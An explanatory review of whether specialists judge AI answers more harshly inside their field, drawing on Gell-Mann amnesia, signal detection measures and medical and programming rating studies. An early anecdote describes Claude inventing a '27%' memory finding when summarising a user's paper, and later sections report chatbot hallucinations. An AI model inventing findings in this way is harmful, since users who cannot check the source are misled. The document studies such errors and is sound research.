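# Do experts judge AI output harshly inside their field and leniently outside it?

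## The claim and the separate things it could mean

People who use AI chatbots often report that the answers look weak on the subject they know best and impressive on nearly everything else. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it. They answer questions about tax law as readily as questions about Baroque music, but few users can check both answers. Most people know one or two fields well, and outside those fields they judge an answer by how it reads and by what they already expect of the system.

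Whether the claim is true matters beyond casual use. AI companies pay people to score their models' answers and then train the models on the scores, so a systematic difference between how specialists and other people score could affect the models. An employer asking whether an AI tool is good enough may also get a different answer from someone who does the work than from someone who only manages it.

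Miessler (2026), in *Avoid the AI Expertise Trap*, gives a compact version: an AI system sounds smarter with each step away from the listener's own expertise, so the best test of a new system is a set of deep questions on a subject the tester has mastered. Other writers describe single episodes. In April 2026 Claude summarised a research paper and reported a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The user had co-written the paper. It was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups, it had nothing to do with memory, and it contained no such figure. As Illingworth recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), the summary was fluent and the exact percentage made it feel checked; he caught the error only because the paper was his. King (2025), in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, describes both halves of the pattern in one person. King, a professional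 evaluator, always has to correct AI drafts on his own topics, yet in a supermarket he took an AI tool's advice on gluten-free flour for fish batter at face value. (The batter came out crispy but a little bland.)

### A remark about newspapers

The novelist Michael Crichton made the same observation about newspaper readers in *Why Speculate?*, a 2002 speech to the International Leadership Forum. He described a reader who finds an article on a familiar subject so wrong that it reverses cause and effect. Exasperated or amused, the reader turns to foreign affairs and reads on as if the rest of the paper were more reliable. Crichton had discussed the effect with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who noticed such errors in articles about physics, while Crichton noticed them in articles about show business. He called it the "Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect" and admitted that he chose a famous name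 to make himself and the effect seem more important.

The idea was never a laboratory result, though its name makes it sound like one. Crichton had not tested it on readers and cited nobody who had. His speech attacked speculation in the media, and he joked at the start, at the media's expense, that he would speculate too and give his views "without any factual support".

Crichton argued that only amnesia could explain why people keep trusting a newspaper after spotting a bad article in it. In ordinary life, he said, people soon discount everything a habitual liar tells them, and courts have a maxim for the same attitude, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything). But the maxim concerns one witness, and a newspaper has many writers, so a physics reporter's blunders are weak evidence about the correspondent in Jerusalem. A reader might remember the bad article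 well and still have some reason to read on.

In *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, Nielsen applies the argument to chatbots, saying that users notice several errors in one answer, then open a new chat and trust the next answer again. The case for general distrust is stronger here than it was for newspapers, because a single model writes all the answers. It is still not conclusive, since a model can be good at one subject and poor at another. An error in chemistry should lower trust in the model's history answers only to the extent that its quality in the two subjects is correlated.

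*Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, questions the other half of Crichton's story, that specialists find the press full of serious errors. Its author, a biomedical researcher with a doctorate in geometry, reports that leading newspapers covered both fields accurately. In one example, a scientist giving a talk complained about headlines crediting Neanderthal genes for early rising, because these genes account for only a small part of the variation between people. The title of his own talk was just as simplified, and it also implied the wrong direction for the effect. The author suggests that specialists enjoy correcting journalists and treat small slips as proof that the writer has misunderstood the whole field. The post also reviews research on press accuracy, which is mixed. A 2004 comparison found that most newspaper articles conveyed the scientific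 papers accurately, while in a 2015 study scientists reported inaccuracies at rates of about 30 to 35% in most of the categories they rated. None of that research tests whether specialists overreact to small errors. The author, who discloses having a journalist in the family, doesn't claim to have settled the matter, but the same suspicion applies to specialists reading AI output.

### Three claims in one remark

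A rater here is anyone who scores, ranks or checks a piece of work. An in-field rater specialises in the field the work belongs to, and an outside rater does not. Outside raters may be laypeople or specialists in something else, and these two groups can behave quite differently.

One possible meaning is that in-field raters give AI work lower scores than outside raters do. This lower-scores claim leaves open whether the scores are deserved.

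They may also mean that raters judging work in their own field find more of the real flaws. Illingworth's story supports only this claim. He saw an error that almost any other reader would have missed, but this does not show that he scores AI work in his field too low or that other people score it too high.

Crichton and Nielsen describe a different pattern, in which people see flaws in their own field but do not lower their trust elsewhere. Carry-over is the change in trust in one field that comes from seeing AI succeed or fail in another, so they claim that carry-over from failures is missing or weak. Comparing specialists with laypeople cannot establish this, because the claim is about how one person's trust changes over time.

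Any of these claims can be true without the others. Specialists may find more flaws than laypeople but give the same average score, because they also recognise good work that laypeople miss. They may also give AI low scores without finding more errors, because they dislike its style or tend to mark harshly. A chemist who finds every flaw in a chemistry answer may come to distrust AI on every subject or only on chemistry.

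### What a study would need

Suppose chemists rate a set of AI chemistry answers lower than laypeople do. The chemists may have caught errors. They may also be stricter in general, have spent years marking exams, or have used AI more. Most studies of specialists rating AI answers compare different people, so they cannot separate these explanations the way a crossed design can, where the same people rate work both inside and outside their own field.

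Ratings from one group of specialists are not enough to test the claim. If chemists give an AI system's chemistry answers an average of 5 out of 10 and its history answers a 7, the system may just be worse at chemistry. Having historians rate the same answers resolves this. If they also give chemistry a 5 and history a 7, the difference lies in the answers. If they give history a 5 and chemistry a 7, the difference depends on the raters' expertise, with each group harsher in its own field.

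Everyone also has to rate the same answers, because in daily life people ask harder questions in their own field. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how domain experts approached a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. They used deliberate strategies to test specific abilities, and they were exacting about numbers, tables, figures and mathematics. People don't usually test a chatbot that way when they ask about fish batter. King's two cases also differ in difficulty, since writing a conference abstract for one's peers is harder than choosing a flour. The difference in questions could therefore explain part of the everyday pattern, even if people judge answers the same way inside and outside their field.

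Even a fully crossed design shows only who gives lower scores. To learn whose scores are accurate, researchers need to check them against reference answers, which are correct answers established independently. Without these, a chemist's 5 could be an accurate mark for a mediocre answer or an unfair mark for a good one. Testing carry-over also requires reference answers, because it begins with an error that someone has to confirm. The order must be fixed too, so that raters first see the AI system do well or badly in their own field, preferably by random assignment, and then rate its work elsewhere. Only a study that has the same people rate both in and out of field, with reference answers for both, can test all three claims together.

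In a blind rating, the rater does not know whether a person or an AI produced the work, so the label "AI" cannot affect the score. If the sample also includes human work, a blind rating shows whether in-field raters are hard on AI or hard on everyone. But the everyday report is about work that people know came from an AI, and distrust of AI can hardly carry over to a text that the reader thinks a colleague wrote. Blind rating therefore suits the lower-scores and flaw-finding claims, while a test of carry-over has to keep the label.

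Research on false news uses a similar design, with politics in place of expertise. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effects from 67 articles in which people rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found false. In 294 of the 303 cases, the same participants rated both kinds, and the fact-checks served as reference answers. In 31 samples, participants rated headlines that suited their own politics and headlines that did not. They told true from false about equally well in both sets, but were much more inclined to disbelieve the unwelcome headlines, including true ones, by 0.78 standard deviations. So the same people can judge one kind of material more harshly than another with no detectable change in their ability to sort good from bad. Expertise differs from political loyalty and should improve the sorting,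 but a study that recorded only average scores would have missed the difference between harsher judgment and better sorting.

### Discernment and severity

Discernment is how well a rater's scores separate sound work from flawed work. Severity is a tendency to score low, or to flag flaws, regardless of the work's quality. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

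The theory starts from the idea that every answer strikes the rater as more or less suspect. Flawed answers look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap: some flawed answers look fine and some sound ones look odd. The rater sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags whatever lies above it. Two proportions describe the outcome. The hit rate H is the share of flawed answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound answers that the rater flags by mistake. Then

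d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first quantity, d′, is the distance between the average flawed answer and the average sound one, as the rater perceives them. It measures discernment, and at zero the rater cannot tell the groups apart. The second, c, locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means reluctance to flag, in other words leniency, and a negative c means severity. Some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so published values need care.

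In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 30 are flawed. A specialist flags 80% of the flawed answers (24) and 10% of the sound ones (7), and passes the other 69. An outsider flags 30% of the flawed answers and also 10% of the sound ones, and passes 84. On these figures, the everyday report is right that the specialist is harsher and finds more of the flawed answers. A severe specialist who flags 95% of the flawed answers and 37% of the sound ones passes only about 46. The table adds a fourth rater, an outsider who uses the first specialist's criterion. Fractional counts are averages over many such batches.

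| Rater | H | F | d′ | c | Answers passed | Flawed answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 69 | 6 |
| Outsider | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 84 | 21 |
| Severe specialist | 95% | 37% | 1.98 | −0.66 | about 46 | 1.5 |
| Outsider with the specialist's criterion | 56% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.22 | about 64 | about 13 |

The severe specialist catches more flaws than the ordinary one, 95% against 80%, but has slightly worse discernment. The severe specialist catches more because they flag more answers of every kind, and so they reject 26 sound answers instead of 7. Counting only the flaws each rater found would therefore make the severe specialist look more discerning. The share of correct verdicts can also mislead. The outsider judges 72 of the 100 answers correctly and the severe specialist about 73, although the outsider accepts most of the bad answers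 and the severe specialist rejects more than a third of the good ones. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the hit rate and the proportion of correct responses both depend on severity as well as discernment.

Other professions have made this mistake. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. His colleagues found this disturbing and mysterious until they learned that it was partly because radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists then learned to screen every image with a lenient standard for what counted as suspicious, and to re-examine the positive ones with a strict standard. Stanislaw and Todorov also report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion drifts, and remedies that work on the criterion would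 fail if the inspectors had become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

Training can produce the same illusion. Bad News is an online game meant to help players recognise misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with certain sets of tweets, players could seem to benefit purely through response bias, the psychologists' term for where the criterion sits. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) analysed judgements of Indian headlines with methods that separate response bias from the ability to tell true headlines from fake ones, and found no evidence that the game improved that ability. A professional education might likewise teach people to doubt more, to tell good work from bad more accurately, or both, and counting the flaws they report cannot show which.

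A more intuitive way to read d′ is as accuracy on a paired test, where a rater sees one flawed and one sound answer side by side and says which is flawed. The rater's criterion doesn't affect the result, because the rater only has to choose the more suspect of the two. By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, the first specialist would choose correctly about 93% of the time and the outsider about 70%.

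This analysis assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve for both flawed and sound answers, and that the two curves have the same spread. If either assumption fails, d′ shifts with the criterion and no longer measures discernment alone. Testing these assumptions requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no flags, which is a reason to collect scores on a scale. In a small sample, a specialist might flag all 30 flawed answers, giving a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each of the totals of flawed and sound answers, before computing the rates.

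### Why ignorance alone does not make a rater lenient

People who cannot see the flaws in a piece of work don't necessarily think well of it, as the last row of the table shows. The outsider in that row has the same poor discernment as the other outsider, 0.76, but flags answers as readily as the specialist. This outsider flags 56% of the flawed answers and 27% of the sound ones, and passes only about 64 answers, fewer than the specialist's 69. Someone who cannot recognise a flaw cannot recognise soundness either, so many answers leave them in doubt, and whether they then pass or flag an answer depends on something other than knowledge.

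That something is the default expectation, the quality that a rater assumes before checking and that fills in for whatever the rater cannot check. The lenient outsider in the second row needs a default of approval: an answer is fine unless something is visibly wrong with it. A simple model makes the role of the default explicit:

rating = w × evidence + (1 − w) × default expectation

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the judgement that rests on what the rater can verify. Suppose an answer's true quality is 5 out of 10, the evidence reflects it accurately, and w is 0.9 for the specialist and 0.3 for the outsider. If both expect an 8, the specialist rates the answer 5.3 and the outsider rates it 7.1, so the specialist is harsher, as in the everyday pattern. If both expect a 3, the specialist rates it 4.8 and the outsider 3.6. The outsider is now harsher, although neither the answer nor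 the outsider's ability to verify it has changed.

In general, the gap between the specialist's and outsider's ratings is 0.6 times the difference between the default and the true quality. Outsiders are too generous when people expect more than AI delivers and too harsh when they expect less, so the gap can change sign as AI improves. If the default stays at 8 and the true quality rises to 9, the specialist's rating is 8.9 and the outsider's is 8.3. The gap between specialists and laypeople in a study from several years ago may have been correct for the models of its time but have the wrong sign for current ones.

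The model also covers discernment, or how well a rater separates better answers from worse ones. Suppose both raters rate one answer worth 3 and another worth 7, with a default of 8. The specialist's ratings are 3.5 and 7.1, and the outsider's are 6.5 and 7.7. The outsider ranks the answers correctly but rates them only 1.2 points apart, compared with the specialist's 3.6, and that 1.2-point gap would be the same with a default of 3. The flaw-finding claim therefore depends on w, while the lower-scores claim depends on both w and the default.

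Whether people accept or doubt AI output by default is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect either answer. Psychologists have found a "truth bias" in conversation: people tend to accept what others tell them, perhaps because most of it is true. People could come to treat a chatbot the same way if it is usually right about everyday matters, and its polished prose may help persuade them, as the 27% did in Illingworth's summary. But news readers, whom Crichton thought credulous, tend towards doubt in experiments. Pfänder and Altay found them somewhat better at calling false headlines false than at calling true headlines true. Those participants were mostly rating isolated headlines online and knew they were being asked about accuracy, so they were probably more on guard than someone casually reading a newspaper. Still, the experiments show that people don't always accept what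 they read by default.

Some AI users report low trust in AI outside their own field. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative survey about hallucinations (fluent statements by a language model that are false), one participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, "especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself". This reverses the pattern Miessler describes. Only about 3% of participants explicitly expressed unrestricted trust; a mixture of general confidence and wariness was more common. After encountering hallucinations, 49% reported unchanged trust and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. People's survey answers may differ from their everyday behaviour.

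In the model, carry-over works by changing the default. Suppose a chemist watches an AI system fail at chemistry and so lowers the default for all its work from 8 to 3. The chemist's rating of a history answer worth 5 then falls from 7.1 to 3.6, even though the chemist has learned nothing about history and can't check any more of the answer than before. Without carry-over, the rating stays at 7.1.

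## How specialists and others rate the same AI answers

Much of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked specialists and other people to rate the same chatbot answers to patients' questions. Several of these studies used OpenAI models that are years out of date, such as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those models' error rates are a poor guide to current AI, but the ratings still show how differently two groups can judge the same text.

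### Where specialists gave lower scores

In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, 32 paediatric lung specialists and 32 general paediatricians rated ten answers about children's coughs from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The specialists were harsher on all four measures. They gave the answers lower median scores for trustworthiness (6.00 against 7.15) and value (5.55 against 6.90), and found them less comprehensive (5.40 against 6.50) and more dangerous (4.85 against 3.30). The scores differed clearly even though the difference in specialism was modest, since general paediatricians treat coughs all the time. The claim that specialists give lower ratings holds here, but these averages can't show whether the specialists had found more errors or were just stricter.

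*ChatGPT as a Source for Patient Information on Patellofemoral Surgery* (Frodl, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller study with a wider range of raters. GPT-4 answered 12 questions about the joint between the kneecap and the thighbone. Four specialists in that joint, seven doctors from other specialties such as gynaecology and urology, and six laypeople gave each answer a total of 4 to 40 points for coherence, thoroughness, style and overall quality. The specialists averaged 29.3 points and everyone else averaged 35.3. The doctors from other specialties scored the answers much as the laypeople did.

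Half of the questions were basic and half advanced. When the questions asked for a description, the specialists' average rating fell from 29.7 on the basic ones to 26.7 on the advanced ones. When they asked for a recommendation, it fell from 31.9 to 29.0. The other raters stayed at about 35 throughout, which suggests that they scored from a default expectation. This pattern would fit GPT-4 doing worse on advanced questions and only the specialists being able to tell. But the study had no reference answers, so nobody established that the advanced answers were worse. The specialists had also helped write the questions and sort them by difficulty, so they may have expected worse answers to the advanced ones. Frodl and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

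Specialists may also give low scores because they hold answers to a higher standard. In *Evaluation of the accuracy of ChatGPT in answering asthma-related questions*, six asthma specialists scored the same answers from two points of view. Judging as specialists, they mostly called the answers correct but insufficient, or partly correct and partly incorrect. When they judged from a layperson's point of view, 55% of their ratings were "totally correct". They knew just as much about asthma both times, so a difference in their ability to spot flaws can't explain the change. However, they were only guessing at what laypeople need, and real laypeople might have wanted more.

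Intended use mattered similarly in *Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023), a study of ten experts from fields as different as toxicology and ballroom dancing. Each expert wrote ten questions about their own field and rated the answers from ChatGPT and another chatbot, YouChat. Three would recommend ChatGPT for professional use, but seven would recommend it for general questions about their field. A specialist who complains that AI is weak in their field may therefore mean that it isn't good enough for their own work, while still thinking it good enough for everyone else.

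### What laypeople miss

Laypeople's leniency matters most when they might act on bad advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 answers by doctors. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten of these without knowing the source.

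The participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively. They were about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as a doctor's. If "not valid" counts as a flag, they flagged 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 (weak discernment) and a c of about 1.4 (strong leniency). The participants didn't know which answers came from an AI, so the leniency did not depend on an AI label.

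The low-accuracy labels may overstate the AI's errors, though. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the four physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" or worse, so an answer could get that label without any physician calling it wrong. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI. In a follow-up, three of them rated the doctors' answers as well, again knowing the sources, and scored the AI's answers significantly lower. Six other physicians rated both kinds blind and found no significant difference in accuracy. The two groups were different people, and only nine in all, but the result suggests some of the low-accuracy labels reflect harshness towards AI. If so, the laypeople missed fewer real errors than the labels indicate.

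Hedrih (2025), who covers the *NEJM AI* study in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors on such forums are usually volunteers and may not give their most thorough answers. This may be part of the reason laypeople trusted a weak AI answer as much as a doctor's.

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions with those in a published guide to inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), a group of chronic gut disorders. Specialists had written most of the guide. Three IBD doctors and three IBD patients compared the answers without being told which were ChatGPT's. The doctors rated the guide more accurate, while the patients slightly favored ChatGPT.

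The statistical evidence for the doctors' preference was weak (p = 0.02, in a study with many comparisons), and neither group saw a significant difference in overall quality. The patients had to be new to the guide but the doctors did not, so the doctors might have recognised its advice. With three people in each group, the result may reflect these six individuals as much as a general difference between doctors and patients.

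In 2026, *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* reported that young people rated ChatGPT's answers above health professionals' answers for relevance and usefulness, whereas health professionals saw no significant difference. This need not mean that either group is mistaken. Young people have some authority on whether advice is relevant and useful to them, though they are less well placed to judge whether it is clinically sound, which the ratings did not measure.

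Laypeople sometimes know they can't check what they are reading. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, a 2025 study of AI summaries, people without medical training said they had trouble spotting factual errors in long documents. The researchers then left two sets of documents out of the lay evaluation. Studies that require everyone to give a score don't show this kind of uncertainty.

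### Where specialists were more generous

Some specialists have given AI answers higher scores than outside raters did. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025) collected the 25 questions that patients asked most often at an inflammatory bowel disease (IBD) clinic. GPT-4 answered all of them, and so did two IBD specialists. Six other IBD specialists and six gastroenterologists who don't specialise in IBD then rated the answers blind. The specialist raters gave an average score of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.95 from the others, and scored higher on all four measures, including accuracy (4.44 against 3.96).

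These averages combine the chatbot's answers with the human ones, so they can't show whether the specialists were more generous to GPT-4. However, the raters correctly identified only a third of the chatbot's answers, so they had little opportunity to treat AI work differently. The paper's discussion section describes the specialists as more critical and the others as often giving higher scores. This contradicts the abstract and the tables, which agree that the specialists gave higher scores and are the better sources to rely on.

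*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, suggests how specialists can be both more generous and more discerning than patients. It took 100 questions from a German website where doctors answer patients, 20 from each of five medical specialties. Sixty-four patients rated answers by GPT-4 and by the website's doctors, without knowing which were which. Fifteen specialists, three from each field, rated the answers in their own field. Both groups rated on a five-point scale whether the answer would have helped them.

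The patients gave GPT-4 an average of 4.04. Of its 100 answers, 16 were flagged by at least one specialist as containing potentially harmful advice. Specialists gave those answers an average of 3.93 for usefulness and the other 84 an average of 4.59, which puts their overall average at about 4.5, well above the patients'. The patients' ratings did not differ between flagged and unflagged answers.

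On these figures, the specialists were better at telling the flagged answers from the rest, without being harsher overall. The evidence that they were better at this is partly circular, because the same specialists flagged and rated the answers, and anyone who thinks an answer is harmful will probably also rate it less useful. They also disagreed about harm, as 15 of the 16 flagged answers were flagged by only one of the three specialists. The evidence that they weren't harsher is stronger. They also rated GPT-4 4.51 for correctness, compared with 3.55 for the website's doctors, so they were far from dismissive of AI even in their own field.

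Expertise can also have no consistent effect on ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) used 70 medication questions that healthcare staff had sent to a hospital's drug information centre. Three doctors compared the centre's replies with GPT-3.5's. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" rater four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23. Each doctor reported whether they had found any factual errors in each reply.

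The table shows how often they did. Its last two columns are rough equivalents of d′ and c, calculated as if every chatbot answer were flawed and every physician's answer were sound.

| Rater | Chatbot answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged | Separation (like d′) | Criterion (like c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

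The expert flagged the most chatbot answers, followed by the beginner and then the advanced rater. The expert flagged 12 of the physicians' answers, three times as many as the beginner. By this calculation, the expert was the most severe rater but was no better than the others at distinguishing the chatbot's answers from the physicians'.

That conclusion depends on the physicians' answers being sound. If some contained real mistakes that only the expert noticed, those correct catches were counted as false alarms. Krichevsky and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign of expertise, but they also say that the raters sometimes counted omissions as errors, and what a reply should include is partly a matter of standards. Without reference answers, the data fit both readings. Each level also had only one rater, so a difference between levels may just reflect the individuals.

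All three raters gave the chatbot, GPT-3.5, a median of 2 out of 5 for quality of information and the physicians a median of 5, and each preferred the physicians' reply at least 97% of the time. A rater did not need to be a pharmacologist to see that GPT-3.5 was doing badly. The raters also identified the chatbot's reply almost every time, so the blinding failed.

### Advice with known errors

Researchers can better separate raters' ability to spot bad advice from their general harshness if they decide in advance which advice is wrong. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group are only partly outsiders, because they often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

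Each participant reviewed eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short patient history, and advice in the form of findings and a diagnosis. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose six cases to have accurate advice and two to have inaccurate advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, and six other radiologists had checked that it was plausible. Some participants read that all their advice came from CHEST-AI, an AI model, and the others that it all came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing on a par with experts.

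Participants rated how much they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. The researchers combined these answers into a quality rating from 1 to 7. Participants also gave their own final diagnosis.

| Effect | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating when the advice was inaccurate | −1.00 | −0.40 |
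| Change in rating when the label said AI | −0.53 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right to reject the advice in both of those cases | 28.3% | 17.3% |

In the first row, which measures discernment, both groups rated inaccurate advice lower, but the drop was two and a half times as large among radiologists. Gaube and colleagues analysed the groups separately and did not test the difference between them. A rough check using their published standard errors puts the difference of 0.60 at about 3.5 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence for the flaw-finding claim, because the researchers planted the errors and did not rely on the raters' opinions to define them.

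Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they believed an AI had produced it. They took off a similar amount whether the advice was accurate or not, so the AI label made them stricter but no better at telling good advice from bad. Other physicians also gave lower ratings to advice they believed came from an AI, though only the radiologists' effect was statistically significant. The gap of 0.31 between the two groups' effects is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, so these results don't show that specialists are more prejudiced against AI than other physicians.

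The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not change how they used its advice. In both groups, diagnoses were about as accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI as when it was labeled as coming from a person, and inaccurate advice reduced accuracy by about the same amount under either label. More than a quarter of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice. Specialists can rate AI poorly and still follow its advice when it is wrong, so ratings are an uncertain guide to how much people rely on it.

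Two years later, the group ran a similar experiment with the same cases. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians only correct advice. They again varied the label, and whether arrows on the X-ray marked the relevant area. This time the label had no detectable effect on ratings. With the AI label, radiologists rated the advice 0.02 points higher and the other physicians 0.04 points lower. The abstract says that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the statistical results don't support this.

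The radiologists rated the advice 0.24 points higher than the other physicians did. This contradicts the simple claim that specialists give lower scores, but because all the advice was correct, it is what we would expect if radiologists are better at telling good advice from bad. Together, the experiments suggest that radiologists' ratings match the quality of the advice more closely, whether it is good or bad. But the 2023 study could not directly measure how well they tell the two apart, because it included no bad advice.

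The label effect may have disappeared because participants saw incorrect advice in the 2021 study but not in the 2023 one. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only condition the studies shared. Advice labelled as AI averaged 4.96 in 2021 and 5.28 in 2023, while advice labelled as human averaged 5.28 and 5.26. Perhaps the same mistakes lower people's ratings of an AI more than their ratings of a colleague. But the two studies had different participants, and attitudes to AI may have changed between them.

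Non-specialists can benefit from being easier to persuade. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, neurologists diagnosed real cases of nerve disease and then saw GPT-4o's suggestions. Those who didn't specialise in such diseases changed 21.8% of their answers, while specialists changed 9.1%. The non-specialists' accuracy rose slightly, from 63% to 65.4% for the leading diagnosis, and from 77.5% to 81.5% when alternative diagnoses also counted. The specialists had less reason to change their answers because they had less to learn from the AI. Their accuracy by the broader measure started at 90.2% and rose to 90.8%.

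### Programmers checking code

Programming differs from medicine in that a programmer who doubts an answer can often run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, using the free version of the time, which was based on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information.

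They then gave 12 programmers, 11 of whom were students, pairs of answers to the same question. One answer came from ChatGPT and the other from a person, in random order and with identical formatting. Participants had 20 minutes to rate as many of the eight pairs as they could. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the answers on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

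On average, the programmers saw that the human answers were more correct, rating them 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. But they failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the pairs, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were wrong. In interviews, seven participants said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable answers had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

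Kabir and colleagues could check that last explanation because participants had rated their familiarity with each topic before seeing the answers. The researchers found no significant relationship between topic expertise and overlooking errors. This is weak evidence against the flaw-finding claim. With only 12 participants and 56 pairs of ratings, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Participants rated their own familiarity and could skip topics they didn't know, which excluded some of the cases where lack of knowledge should have mattered most. Every participant also tested code from at least one answer, which may also have narrowed the gap, since experts and novices can both see when code fails to run.

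Programmers may prefer an answer for reasons other than correctness, even when they judge correctness. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers compared answers from ChatGPT and Stack Overflow. Across 300 ratings, their preference for ChatGPT's answer correlated at only 0.26 with how correct they thought it was. Readability and informativeness mattered more. Specialists who notice an error may still prefer the answer that contains it, so asking them only which answer is better can understate what they know.

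### The missing crossed test

A search of preprints found no study that asked the same specialists to rate AI work both inside and outside their own field, with reference answers for both. One may exist elsewhere, but the available evidence comes mainly from comparisons between different people.

The study by Kabir and colleagues comes closest to comparing the same people's ratings inside and outside their field, since each programmer rated answers on topics they knew to different degrees. But all the topics belonged to programming. A programmer who knows Python well and PHP less well can still follow most of a PHP answer, and can judge it much better than an answer about kidney disease.

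Specialists may use a rating scale differently, so comparing the ratings each gave in their own field cannot replace a crossed test. In the study by Peskoff and Stewart, an opera expert asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American. ChatGPT said no, but noted that she was born in New York, and the expert gave it 1 out of 5 for accuracy. YouChat said yes and got only a 2. The quantum computing expert gave the chatbots a 5 and a 4 on whether quantum computers can exist in the physical world. We can't tell from these scores whether the chatbots were worse at opera or the opera expert was harder to please.

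Research on newer models also lacks a comparison between specialists and human outsiders rating the same answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) instead compared specialists with AI judges. It collected specialists' blind preferences between AI tools' answers to real clinical questions, on a large scale, and then had leading AI models judge the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which tool was best, but they differed significantly on the rest of the ranking and found larger differences between the tools. AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for specialists when the ranking below first place matters.

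A crossed test, in which specialists rate answers both inside and outside their field, would need little new material. Armbruster and colleagues had 100 questions from five specialties, blinded answers to each, and three specialists per field, but each specialist rated only the answers to the 20 questions in their own field. The study would have provided the missing test if the specialists had also rated answers from the other fields and an independent panel had established which answers were wrong.

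## Writing and translation, where quality is partly taste

Experts cannot establish a correct score for a short story the way a panel of doctors can establish that a medical answer is wrong. If an editor finds an AI story dull and a commuter enjoys it, neither has obviously made a mistake. Researchers therefore need to define "overrate" before they can test whether outsiders overrate AI writing.

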